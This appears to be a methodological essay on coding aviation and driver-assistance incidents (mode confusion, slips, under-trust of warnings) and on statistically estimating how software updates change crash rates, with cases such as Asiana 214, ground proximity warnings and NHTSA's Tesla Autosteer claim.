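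Coders, like crews, can misjudge the cause of a fault from first impressions. Pilots had caused all 11 cases of waypoints vanishing from the stored flight plan in which the source could be identified, although a computer fault would have been a natural first guess. By contrast, autopilot disconnections had technical causes in eight cases out of ten. Pilots who blamed a malfunction often said that they had contacted maintenance but rarely said what maintenance found, so coders can seldom confirm an equipment fault from an ASRS report.

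A pilot's response to an automation surprise is weak evidence of trust in the automation. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare automation levels, pilots switched to manual control in 90 and used automation to recover in the other 110. Those who switched may have done so simply because it was the quickest way back to the right altitude.

### A decision rule

The coder can work through four questions in order, and should answer all of them even after a "yes".

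1. Did the automation behave as designed in the active mode, and did the display show that mode correctly? If not, record an equipment fault, and mark it as confirmed only if logs or maintenance findings support it.
2. Did the operator intend the input that changed the mode or setting? If not, record a slip. A slip can start a longer confusion, as at Nagoya in 1994, where the crew accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing.
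3. Did the operator then act on a belief that another mode was active? If a callout, a later input or testimony supports this, record mode confusion. If the modes differ but nothing shows what the operator believed, record a mismatch and leave the confusion entry blank.
4. Would a well-calibrated operator have seen the car or aircraft going wrong in time to act? If so, and this operator did not, record a monitoring failure.

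The rule gives the following codes for cases that could otherwise end up under the single heading of "automation error".

| Case | Fault | Slip | Mode confusion | Monitoring failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical inadvertent override | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Mistyped waypoint, corrected at once | No | Yes | No | No |
| Airbus A310 at Bucharest, 1995 | Yes | No | No | Probably |

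Asiana 214 involved no slip because the pilot apparently meant to select FLCH but misjudged what it would do. At Bucharest, one engine's throttle jammed at take-off thrust while the other slowly returned to idle, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The crew made only small control inputs until seconds before impact, which suggests a monitoring failure in addition to the fault.

When pilots believe a false alert, the coder should record a fault and not mode confusion, because the pilots have read the display correctly. For example, during a take-off from São Paulo in 1996, the pilots of a Fokker 100 received a false alert that the autopilot had disconnected, when a thrust reverser had actually deployed.

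### When an update moves a control or renames a mode

An update that changes a control, for example so that a second pull of a stalk cancels the steering, can cause more crashes without changing drivers' trust. Suppose lane-keeping handles 98 of every 100 sharp bends when it is on and none when it is off, and drivers know this. An update then moves the control, and the number of bends at which drivers wrongly believe lane-keeping is on rises from 1 to 10 in every 1,000 they leave to the car.

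Before the update, drivers needed to intervene at about 21 of those 1,000 bends (the one where the steering was off, plus 2% of the other 999). Now they need to intervene at about 30. Their trust in lane-keeping still matches its capability, so a questionnaire about how well the car steers would show no change. An analyst who had only the crash count might well conclude that the update made drivers over-trust the car.

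Changing what a mode name means can mislead even a driver who checks the display every time. If "Assist" used to control both speed and steering but controls only speed after an update, the driver will see "Assist" and wrongly expect the car to steer.

Changes between aircraft types provide a partial parallel. Cox writes that in older models, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle before adjusting thrust temporarily. With HOLD, moving the levers was enough to take control from the autothrottle, so a familiar movement had a new effect. In another part of the Asiana accident, the pilot flying never trimmed the 777 after disconnecting the autopilot. Bramble suspected a habit from the Airbus A320 the pilot had flown before, which he had not needed to trim by hand. Because he did not trim the 777, he did not feel a change in the controls that would have helped him notice the falling speed.

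To look for such habits after an update, a coder can work out what the operator's inputs would have done under the old version. If those inputs would have been correct, the changed control is a likely cause. Operators who never used the old version are a useful comparison, because they have no old habit to carry over. This check requires knowing the software version, so it should come after the blind coding.

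Timing may also help distinguish mode confusion from over-trust. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had flown it in airline service for about three months. Confusion over a moved control should therefore be most common soon after the update and fade with practice, while over-trust is more likely to grow with each uneventful trip. The study concerned pilots new to an aircraft, so three months is only a rough guide for an update that changes one button.

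Renaming a mode can also cause analysts to miss reports. If they search pilots' narratives only for the old name, reports of confusion will appear to fall as soon as pilots start using the new one.

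## Coding under-trust

Operators who under-trust a system seldom crash as a result. A driver who leaves lane-keeping off, or takes over at a bend the car would have handled, is driving by hand. Suppose that in one year drivers take over needlessly 10,000 times and 100 times fail to take over when they should. If one needless takeover and half of the failures end in a crash, the accident records will contain one case of under-reliance and 50 of over-reliance, although needless takeovers were 100 times as common.

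Warning systems are an exception, because an operator who ignores a genuine warning or responds to it late may well have an accident. Most of the good evidence on under-trust therefore concerns responses to alarms, including pilots' failures to follow resolution advisories.

Other traces, such as a disabled system, are harder to interpret. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), guidance from the airlines' trade body, draws on alerts recorded by Honeywell's terrain warning units. In 65% of the terrain alerts, neither pilot had selected the terrain display beforehand. The pilots may have doubted its value or wanted the weather radar on that screen.

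Complaints are also ambiguous evidence of under-trust. A driver who tells NHTSA that the car braked hard for no reason is describing a fault in the car. If the driver then stops using the system, they may be responding appropriately to that fault rather than under-trusting the system.

Pilots can complain about alarms and still obey them. Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, found 258 relevant cases among about 23,000 ASRS reports. In 29 of them, the reporter complained of a terrain alarm that was false or seemed inappropriate. But terrain alarms, in the cockpit or on the controller's radar, were the first thing to prompt the recovery in about 18 serious incidents, and in six of those they were apparently the only warning.

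### Ground proximity warnings

Airlines began installing ground proximity warning systems in the 1970s to stop crews from flying working aircraft into the ground. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, a 1981 letter to the FAA, reports that unwanted warnings from early versions reached one in every ten approaches. Boeing reported that pilots normally respond to a critical warning in 1 to 4 seconds, but that flight and voice recorders showed them taking 5 to 15 seconds or longer to respond to "pull up".

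Boeing called this the "delayed response syndrome" and gave two reasons for it. Pilots had learned to check their instruments before acting, which fits under-trust. Most of the warnings also came while a controller was directing the aircraft by radar, so pilots needed time to get over their surprise. That surprise would slow even a pilot who trusted the system completely.

The NTSB thought two crashes supported Boeing's account. Near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978, a Boeing 727 kept descending for nine seconds while the warning sounded. The flight engineer then switched the warning off, and the aircraft hit the water. On Tenerife in 1980, another 727 hit a ridge five seconds after the warning began.

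Neither crash is clear evidence of distrust. The flight engineer at Pensacola wrongly believed that someone had ordered him to silence the warning. *Safety Recommendation A-92-39 through -44* (NTSB, 1992) adds that both pilots thought the warning was about their rate of descent, which the captain then reduced. They believed the warning but misunderstood it, which was easy to do because early units gave the same "pull up" for four different dangers. The Tenerife pilot applied full thrust and reversed his turn but did not climb, although climbing would have cleared the ridge.

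A warning can also come too late. In 1989, a Boeing 707 with an early ground-proximity warning unit hit a ridge in the Azores 6.5 seconds after the warning started, killing all 144 people on board. A pilot who took 5 seconds to respond would have had 1.5 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that a newer model of the unit could have given up to 28 seconds' warning.

Later versions produced far fewer unwanted alerts. The enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and runways. A 2003 software release, version -218, also stopped the alert for closing too fast on terrain from sounding above 950 feet, so that it would not go off when controllers directed aircraft at 1,000 feet above the ground. IATA reports that 98% of these alerts came from aircraft that had older software or lacked GPS or a related altitude function. Such aircraft may have made most of the flights,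 but even if they made 90% of them, their alert rate per flight would have been about five times that of the others.

*Indispensable Upgrades* (Bateman, 2008) puts unwanted alerts at less than one per 20,000 flights for aircraft with current software and a direct GPS feed, roughly a 2,000-fold improvement on one in ten approaches. Bateman, the Honeywell engineer behind the system, also complained that many airlines had never updated theirs.

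It is less certain that pilots' responses improved as much. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) describes a Honeywell analysis of more than 18 million flights, in which pilots most often responded two seconds after an alert. This is faster than Boeing's 5 to 15 seconds, but it may not show that trust recovered, because the units stopped recording ten seconds after each alert, so a pilot who took 15 seconds would count as not having responded. Honeywell also counted any rise of the nose by more than 1.4 degrees as a response, although 67% of the alerts for descending too fast came below 200 feet, where pilots are about to raise the nose for landing anyway.

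The warning units store their software version, so Honeywell could compare response times between versions. But the published figures combine the versions and omit the date, registration and weather. An American study that Bateman criticised had the opposite gap, because its researchers had airline flight data but not the warning units' software versions.

British airline data provide a better check on pilots' behaviour. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports a Civil Aviation Authority study covering the year from April 2005. Flight data contained 54 "hard" warnings, the most urgent kind, and the authority judged 12 of them genuine. Crews reacted well within the expected time in all 12, although the authority estimated that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as common as genuine ones. This is evidence against widespread disregard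 of warnings, but the sample is small. If crews delayed on one genuine warning in five, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no delay in 12.

The authority expected about 26 hard warnings per million flights. A pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career would get 0.4 on average. A pilot who learned to distrust an early unit has almost no chance to learn from experience that the new software is better, so an airline would have to teach this in a simulator.

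False warnings can also return without a software change. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025) describes a false terrain warning on an airliner, which the foundation attributes to GPS interference. An analyst comparing two software versions should check whether aircraft running one of them flew more often in areas where such interference is common.

### Controllers and conflict alerts

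Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether frequent false alerts led controllers to disregard true ones, the "cry wolf" effect. They examined radar tracks from before and after 495 real alerts. An earlier version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, explains that they counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response, and recorded the response time and whether the aircraft came too close.

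Of the alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. Counting only unanswered alerts would have suggested a cry-wolf effect, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so an unanswered alert could mean that the controller had already solved the problem.

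The study compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and training, and it did not follow the same controllers through a software change. Controllers can also check an alert against a radar picture, whereas a pilot in cloud cannot see the mountain. The result is good evidence that a false-alert rate of about half does not necessarily lead people to disregard alerts, but it provides little evidence about a rate of 95%.

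In the laboratory study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with the alerts less often and tracked better. Ignoring some alerts may therefore have been a sensible use of their attention.

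Researchers cannot use controllers' responses both to decide which alerts were false and to measure trust. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were nuisances, partly from how often and how quickly controllers responded. That estimate may be reasonable, but the method could have classed a genuine alert as a nuisance if controllers had ignored it because they distrusted the system.

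### Reaction times in California test cars

Companies testing autonomous cars in California once had to report how quickly the test driver took control after the car signalled a failure. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds on average across 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds across 487.

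Drivers' reaction times rose slightly as each company's total autonomous mileage grew, with statistically significant correlations of 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz. Dixit and colleagues inferred that drivers reacted more slowly because they had come to trust the cars more. On that reasoning, a coder could treat unusually quick takeovers as a sign of low trust.

The inference is weak. Squaring the correlations shows that mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The mileage is also the company's total, so a driver who joined in the last month would count as having the experience of the whole fleet. And a comparison of the two companies points the other way. Google's cars disengaged about 1.1 times per 1,000 miles and those of Mercedes-Benz about 980 times. If a reliable car made drivers slow, Google's should have been much slower, but the averages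 were almost identical. (The companies' roads and drivers differed too, so this isn't decisive.)

The software also changed over those months. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this and treat better technology as one source of the greater trust. But an update can lengthen reaction times without affecting trust. If it removes the most sudden failures, drivers may have more time to respond to the remaining ones and so hurry less. A change in how a company logs the moment of takeover could also lengthen the recorded times.

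Drivers may also miss a warning. In a simulator study, *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, every driver received an audible and a visual warning, but half reported not seeing the visual one.

Dixit and colleagues also argued that drivers who had experienced many automatic disengagements lost trust and took over more often. Monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements had a correlation of 0.73. But poor software or difficult streets would raise both rates regardless of how much drivers trusted the automation. Google replayed its 69 reported manual takeovers in a simulator and found that 13 would have ended in a collision and the other 56 were also critical to safety, so those drivers were right to take over. Google reported only takeovers that safety required, so it left out the needless ones that could have revealed under-trust.

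Later work has used more data without confirming the link to trust. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, studied 5,328 disengagements over 1.1 million miles and concluded that drivers of these cars must be as alert as ordinary drivers. A literature review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* describes a study of 159,840 disengagements by Boggs and colleagues, who found that the maturity of the technology affected the likelihood of disengagements and stressed the need to separate those initiated by drivers from those initiated by the car. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that only early versions of the state's form required reaction times, which makes that series difficult to extend.

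### When it is reasonable to hesitate

If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, an operator who checks each one before acting avoids 95 needless manoeuvres. If the check takes 5 seconds and the escape manoeuvre takes 12, an operator with 30 seconds' warning can do both with 13 seconds to spare. With 15 seconds' warning, the operator has only 10 seconds left after the check, which is too short for the manoeuvre, and will crash in the five genuine cases.

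Often the operator doesn't know exactly how much time there is. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are genuine, *q* the chance that stopping to check turns a genuine alert into a crash, *H* the harm of a crash and *c* the cost of a needless manoeuvre. If the check itself costs nothing and always gives the right answer, checking first is better when

*pqH* < (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *p* is 0.05, *qH* must be less than 19*c*. If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as a needless climb, the pilot should check first only if the delay would prove fatal in fewer than about 1 in 5,000 genuine cases. A pilot in cloud near mountains can't count on so low a risk, but a controller who sees a conflict developing well in advance often can.

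Suppose an update cuts the false share from 95% to 50%. The limit on *qH* then falls from 19*c* to *c*, so some pauses that were reasonable on the old version count as under-reliance on the new one.

The coder also needs to know the airline's procedure and the weather. Of the 12 airlines whose procedures the NTSB examined for its 1981 letter, eight required an immediate pull-up, and one allowed crews not to pull up if the warning was clearly a malfunction or there was clearly no danger. Under IATA's guidance, crews should act at once at night or in cloud. In clear daylight, they should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure it is safe.

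### Criteria for a refusal or a takeover

The coder compares the operator with a well-calibrated one here too, but a refusal or takeover counts as under-reliance only if two other conditions are also met. The software version in use must have given a correct warning or been able to handle the situation, and the operator must have noticed the warning or known that the system was available. Evidence of under-trust could be an earlier remark on the voice recorder, or a habit of switching the system off because "it's always wrong". The coder should first rule out surprise, misunderstanding and a rule that required manual control.

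| Case | Under-reliance | Under-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pensacola, 1978 | Yes | Blank, since the pilots misread the warning |
| Tenerife, 1980 | Partly, since the pilot acted but did not climb | Blank |
| Azores, 1989 | Possibly, with 6.5 seconds to act | Blank |
| Controller who resolves a conflict before the alert | No | No |
| Google's 69 reported takeovers | No | No |
| Invented case: in cloud, a pilot says "ignore it, it does that here" and continues despite a genuine warning | Yes | Yes |

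Takeovers are harder to code than refused warnings, because once the driver acts, the coder can't see what the car would have done. Ayoub and colleagues avoided this problem in a video experiment by showing what the car did after each choice, so they could calculate how often the choices matched the car's behavior. For real cars, a coder needs a simulated replay like Google's, or many trips in which other drivers left the same software version engaged at the same place.

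One needless takeover is weak evidence of under-trust. Taking over requires almost no effort from a Level 2 driver, and a driver whose trust is well calibrated may do it whenever there is any doubt. The coder should look for repeated takeovers in situations that the software version handles reliably, and for a reason the driver gave at the time, because a driver who takes over at the same bend every morning may just enjoy driving it.

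## Tying incidents to software versions and estimating the change

After coding the incidents, an analyst can sort them by software version and test whether their rate changed. This is simple if the records show when each vehicle received the update and how far it drove on each version. Usually some of that information is missing, and the way the analyst fills the gaps can be enough to make the rate appear to change a lot. The best-known claim of this kind, that Tesla's Autosteer cut crashes by almost 40%, had this problem.

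### Dating each installation

Suppose a manufacturer releases an update on 1 March that cuts crashes by 30%, and owners install it at a steady pace over the next eight weeks. Cars then run the old version for an average of four weeks after the release. If an analyst counts all driving in the twelve weeks from 1 March as "after" the update, a third of that driving was on the old version, and crashes appear to fall by only 20%.

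The changeover date should be the day the new version first ran on that particular car or aircraft. Airlines' maintenance records should show this date for each aircraft. A carmaker can log it remotely, and should also log the odometer reading, which divides the car's mileage between the two versions. If the log has only one reading from before installation and one from after, the miles between them could belong to either version. The analyst should then calculate the result twice, assigning all those miles first to the old version and then to the new one, and report both results.

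A driver may install an update without using what it adds. Tesla's December 2023 recall added an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, but the option was off by default in cars that received the recall as an update. If a tenth of drivers turn on such an option and it prevents 30% of their mode-confusion crashes, those crashes fall by about 3% across all updated cars. Comparing drivers who turned it on with those who didn't would give a larger estimate, but the two groups may differ in how carefully they drive.

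The analyst also has to decide which miles to count. Miles with the system on are the natural denominator for a question about supervision, but an update can change who drives those miles. The same recall introduced one-week suspensions from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings. In an invented example, inattentive drivers account for 5% of miles with the system on and have 4 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 0.3. The overall rate is 0.49. If suspensions remove half of the inattentive drivers' miles, the rate falls to 0.39, although nobody is supervising the system any better. Some of the suspended drivers will crash while driving by hand, so the analyst should also compare crash rates over all miles, with the system on or off.

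### The table to ask for

NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for nearly all the data this work requires when it began checking whether the recall had worked. Its letter of 6 May is a good model for a data table.

| Data requested | Level of detail | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dates when Tesla sent the update and the car installed it | Each car | Assigning crashes to versions |
| Miles with Autopilot on and off | By month to 12 December 2023, then by week | Exposure |
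| Hands-on-wheel warnings | By the same periods, then also by whether the car had the update | Warnings per mile |
| Strikes, strikeouts and suspensions | Each car, with dates, and weekly totals | Finding drivers who often ignore warnings |
| Crashes | Time, road class, driving mode, firmware, warnings on that trip and time since the last one | Coding each case |
| Other changes to the system | Each change since July 2023, with date and version numbers | Separating the update from other changes |
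| How Tesla learns of crashes | Each source, by month, with any changes to it | Detecting changes in reporting |

A driver gets a strike for letting a warning escalate or for receiving warnings too often. Three strikes make a strikeout, which forces Autopilot off. A suspension follows after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera.

The letter also included a request for the dates when each car had Full Self-Driving (FSD), including on free trials. An analyst can use these dates to account for drivers who switched systems during the study.

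For the weeks after the recall, NHTSA asked Tesla to split the miles driven with Autopilot on by whether the car had the update, but didn't ask for the same split of the miles driven with Autopilot off. An analyst therefore couldn't tell from these totals whether drivers with the update used Autopilot for a larger share of their driving than drivers without it. That share is the simplest measure of reliance, and anyone copying the table would need to add the missing split to calculate it.

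### Before and after

The simplest comparison is the crash rate on the new version divided by the rate on the old one. Suppose a fleet has 30 crashes in 60 million miles before an update and 21 in 60 million miles after it. The rates are 0.50 and 0.35 per million miles, so the rate ratio is 0.70, a fall of 30%.

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size. If crashes happen independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio depends only on the two counts:

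√(1/30 + 1/21) ≈ 0.285.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.70 × *e*^(±1.96 × 0.285), or about 0.40 to 1.22. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 60% drop in crashes to a 22% rise after the update. If crashes come in clusters, for example on icy days, the uncertainty is greater than this interval shows.

An analyst can work out in advance how many crashes a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio *R* at the usual 5% significance level, with equal exposure on both sides, the number of crashes before the update must be about

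*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*R*) / (ln *R*)².

For *R* = 0.70, this gives about 150 crashes before and 105 after. At the rates in the example, that takes 300 million miles on each version, five times as many as the fleet drove. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 1,500 crashes before the update. Few manufacturers leave a version unchanged long enough to collect that many serious crashes, so analysts often have to use more frequent events, such as warnings or hard braking.

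Even with data on enough crashes, a before-and-after comparison shows the effect of the update only if nothing else that affects crashes changed between the two periods. The start of winter, a change in fuel prices or a new speed limit could also affect the number of crashes.

### Cars that have not yet updated

Cars still on the old version are driven in the same winter and under the same speed limits. Suppose a comparison group of these cars had 30 crashes in the first period and 25 in the second, over 60 million miles in each, for a ratio of 0.83. Dividing the updated cars' ratio of 0.70 by 0.83 gives 0.84, so the update accounts for a fall of about 16% and something else accounts for the rest. This design is called difference in differences, although a ratio of ratios is easier to use with rates.

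The extra group adds its own chance variation, which makes the result less precise. The standard error now includes all four counts, √(1/30 + 1/21 + 1/30 + 1/25) ≈ 0.39, and the wider interval runs from 0.39 to 1.81.

With this design, the analyst has to assume that, without the update, crash rates in both groups would have changed in the same proportion. Plotting both crash rates over several months before the update can show whether they moved together then. The assumption becomes weaker as a rollout continues. After three months, the cars still on the old version may belong mainly to people who rarely drive them or who have no Wi-Fi at home. Their drivers may also have read about the update in the news and become more careful, which would hide part of the update's effect.

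### Looking for a break in a trend

If nearly every vehicle updates at once, there is no comparison group, but the analyst can extend the earlier trend and see whether the data depart from it. This is an interrupted time series. For crashes in week *t*, with an update in week *t*₀, a common model is

log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + *a* + *bt* + *cU* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*U*,

where *U* is 0 before the update and 1 after it. The existing trend is *b*, the sudden jump at the update is *c*, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. If installation takes several weeks, *U* can be the share of miles that cars drove on the new version. The analyst has to assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened in the same weeks. A jump is fairly convincing evidence, but a change in slope could have many causes.

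Tesla's published mileage shows why the trend before an update matters. *Article 39*, Tesla's fleet data supporting an application for approval in Europe, reports that highways accounted for 68% of the miles that customers in North America drove with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2024, and 63% in 2025. Tesla attributes the change to version 13, released at the end of 2024, but the highway share had been falling throughout that year, from 73.2% in the first quarter to 65.8% in the fourth. It fell another 1.7 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025, about the same as in each of the two quarters before version 13. Version 13 may have kept the decline going, but the figures show no break in the trend when it was released.

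### The Autosteer claim

Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping function, reached Tesla owners in October 2015, many of them through an over-the-air update. In January 2017, when NHTSA (2017) closed its investigation of the fatal truck crash in Florida, it reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the finding on Twitter, and Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives.

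According to a footnote in the report, the rates covered all the miles the cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on, which should have made readers cautious. Autosteer can hardly prevent a crash while it is off. If it caused the whole fall, drivers must have been using it when nearly 40% of their airbag crashes would otherwise have happened, and it must have prevented every one of those crashes. If it prevented only half of the crashes that would have happened while it was on, drivers must have been using it when nearly 80% of their airbag crashes would have happened.

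NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or the number of miles. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, requested them in February 2017, sued in June and received them in November 2018. It published its results in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

NHTSA did the division correctly. Its data contained 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles, which agrees with the 1.3 that Electrek reported. After Autosteer, there were 192 in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39%.

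NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage at which each car installed Autosteer, but instead received the last reading before installation and the next reading after it. Often the two readings were far apart or one was missing. Quality Control Systems Corp. grouped the cars by what it could tell from these readings.

| Installation mileage | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
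|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Somewhere before the only reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading, so NHTSA apparently assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

(Another 135 cars had other gaps in their data.)

In the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer was installed but no miles, which inflated the "before" rate. The 14,260 cars must have driven some distance before installation. If each had driven about 2,900 miles, that would add 41 million miles to the "before" total, lowering the "before" rate to 0.81 and eliminating the fall in the crash rate.

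Among the 8,881 cars with two readings, NHTSA left out the miles between the readings, which totaled about 59 million, or 2.6 times the miles it counted before Autosteer. Assigning all of them to the period after installation gives an after-to-before rate ratio of about 0.23. Splitting them evenly gives 0.70, and assigning all of them to the period before gives 1.6. The data for this group are therefore compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in the rate. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the missing miles were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the "before" period more.

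Only the 5,714 cars with an exact installation mileage have complete data. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The formula above gives an interval of about 1.04 to 2.43 for that ratio of 1.59, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed. That figure is less credible than the 59%. Crashes doubled partly because the cars drove further after installation, so allowing for mileage should bring the estimate below 2. The estimate rose instead because, in this model, cars with more miles were less likely to crash. The company noticed this and suggested that the data might be inaccurate, or that cars might have spent time off the road after a crash.

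Missing crashes are another reason to doubt that Autosteer made these cars more dangerous. A car destroyed in a crash before October 2015 never received Autosteer, so it can't appear in a group of cars that drove both with and without it. Of the 86 cars with airbag crashes before installation, 83 later drove with Autosteer, a surprisingly high number for crashes that severe. If a third of the earlier airbag crashes in the exact-mileage group had destroyed the car, the true number of earlier airbag crashes would be 48 instead of 32, and the "before" rate would be 1.14, close to the 1.21 afterwards.

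The reanalysis shows that NHTSA's data didn't support a 40% fall, but it doesn't establish a rise. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the reanalysis disputed a finding Tesla had promoted. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest". In 2018, the agency had already called its own assessment "cursory".

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on odometer readings, since insurers know how long they covered each car. Analysts at the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American insurers' research body, compared claims for Model S cars with the same hardware before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot. According to IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), a newsletter from HLDI's sister institute, collision claims fell by 13%, while claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change. The analysts couldn't tell which owners had bought Autopilot,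 so the effect in cars that had it could be larger. If half had it, a 13% fall overall would mean a 26% fall in those cars. These mixed results are still hard to reconcile with a 40% fall in airbag crashes.

Both studies lacked a good comparison group. Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out that NHTSA could have asked for data on cars of the same models and years whose owners never bought Autopilot. The crash rates of those cars would have shown how much of any change was unrelated to Autosteer.

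### Errors that look like an effect

#### Early adopters

People who install an update on the first night may be more careful drivers than those who postpone it for a month, or they may just like gadgets more. Suppose early installers have 0.3 crashes per million miles and late installers have 0.5, whatever software they run. While only the early group has the update, updated cars will appear to crash 40% less often. The two groups' crash rates in the months before the release would already show this difference. Comparing each car's crash rate with its own earlier rate removes differences between owners that stay constant.

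#### Several changes in one release

Tesla's version 8.0, released in September 2016, changed the timing of the hands-on-wheel warnings and disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored them. NHTSA noted that it also improved automatic emergency braking and cruise control. If rear-end crashes fell afterwards, either a change in drivers' behavior or the better braking could explain the drop. Tesla's emergency braking works whether or not Autopilot is on, so a similar fall in rear-end crashes with Autopilot off would suggest that the braking was responsible.

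Changes can also accumulate across releases. Tesla enabled forward collision warning on the Model S in January 2015, and emergency braking and blind spot warning that March, seven months before Autosteer. Some of NHTSA's "before" miles therefore came from cars without these features. HLDI limited this problem by starting its "before" period in January 2015, but that left only nine months of data. More recently, Tesla released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not in the 2023 recall. A dated log of every change, like the one in the data request, lets an analyst check whether a fall began with the update under study or with another one.

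When buyers choose features separately, statistical adjustment can help isolate the effect of each one. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) estimated the effect of Nissan's Level 2 system while controlling for the other assistance features on the same car. This is much harder for a software release, because every car receives all the changes together.

#### Regression to the mean

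Manufacturers and regulators often act after a run of crashes, which would usually have ended anyway. If a fleet averages 20 crashes a quarter, chance alone will produce a quarter with 28 or more about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one such quarter in three years is nearly even. If the manufacturer releases an update after a 28-crash quarter and the next quarter has the usual 20, the update appears to have cut crashes by 29%. A peak just before the update in an otherwise flat series is a sign of this problem. The analyst should leave the peak out of the "before" period, use a longer baseline, and see how much of the fall remains.

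#### A short period of caution or testing

Drivers may watch an unfamiliar version closely for the first few weeks or deliberately test what it can do. Caution temporarily lowers the crash rate and testing may raise it, but the analyst can learn little from either effect about how people will use the system in six months. Both effects should fade, so the analyst can group the data by weeks since installation instead of by calendar date, then repeat the comparison without the first month. Crashes are usually too rare to show a weekly pattern, but warnings and takeovers are common enough. Crashes can also rise early because a moved control causes mode confusion, and coders should identify those cases.

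#### Shifts in where drivers use the system

Drivers may take a better system onto harder roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows how much road type can affect crash comparisons. In Tesla's quarterly reports from 2018 to early 2021, cars had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with only active safety features such as emergency braking. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the other miles, and drivers in a large American study crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10%.

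The adjustment depends on what counts as a crash. Goodall used severe and police-reportable crashes, which seemed the closest match to Tesla's definition. If he had used only crashes with an airbag deployment, the rates on and off freeways would have been nearly equal, and adjusting for road type would have changed little. But the study contained only about ten airbag crashes, too few to rely on. The 10% figure is best read as evidence that road type could explain most of Tesla's advantage.

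The same method applies to versions. If Full Self-Driving crashes are also twice as common off the highway, the fall in highway driving from 68% to 63% would raise the overall crash rate by about 4%, even if the software and the drivers stayed the same. The analyst can detect such a shift from the share of miles on each type of road, and remove its effect by calculating a crash rate for each type and weighting those rates by the old version's mix of miles. Weather, darkness and traffic can change too, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for them.

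#### Changes in reporting

When a company changes how it learns of crashes, reports from one source, such as telemetry, usually jump suddenly while reports from the others don't. If the change applies to all cars on the same day, the jump also appears in cars that didn't get the software update. This is why NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly counts from each source. The analyst can repeat the comparison using only sources that stayed the same. Sometimes the driving categories also change. Goodall had to end his series in March 2021 because Tesla replaced its three driving categories with two that he couldn't match to the old ones.

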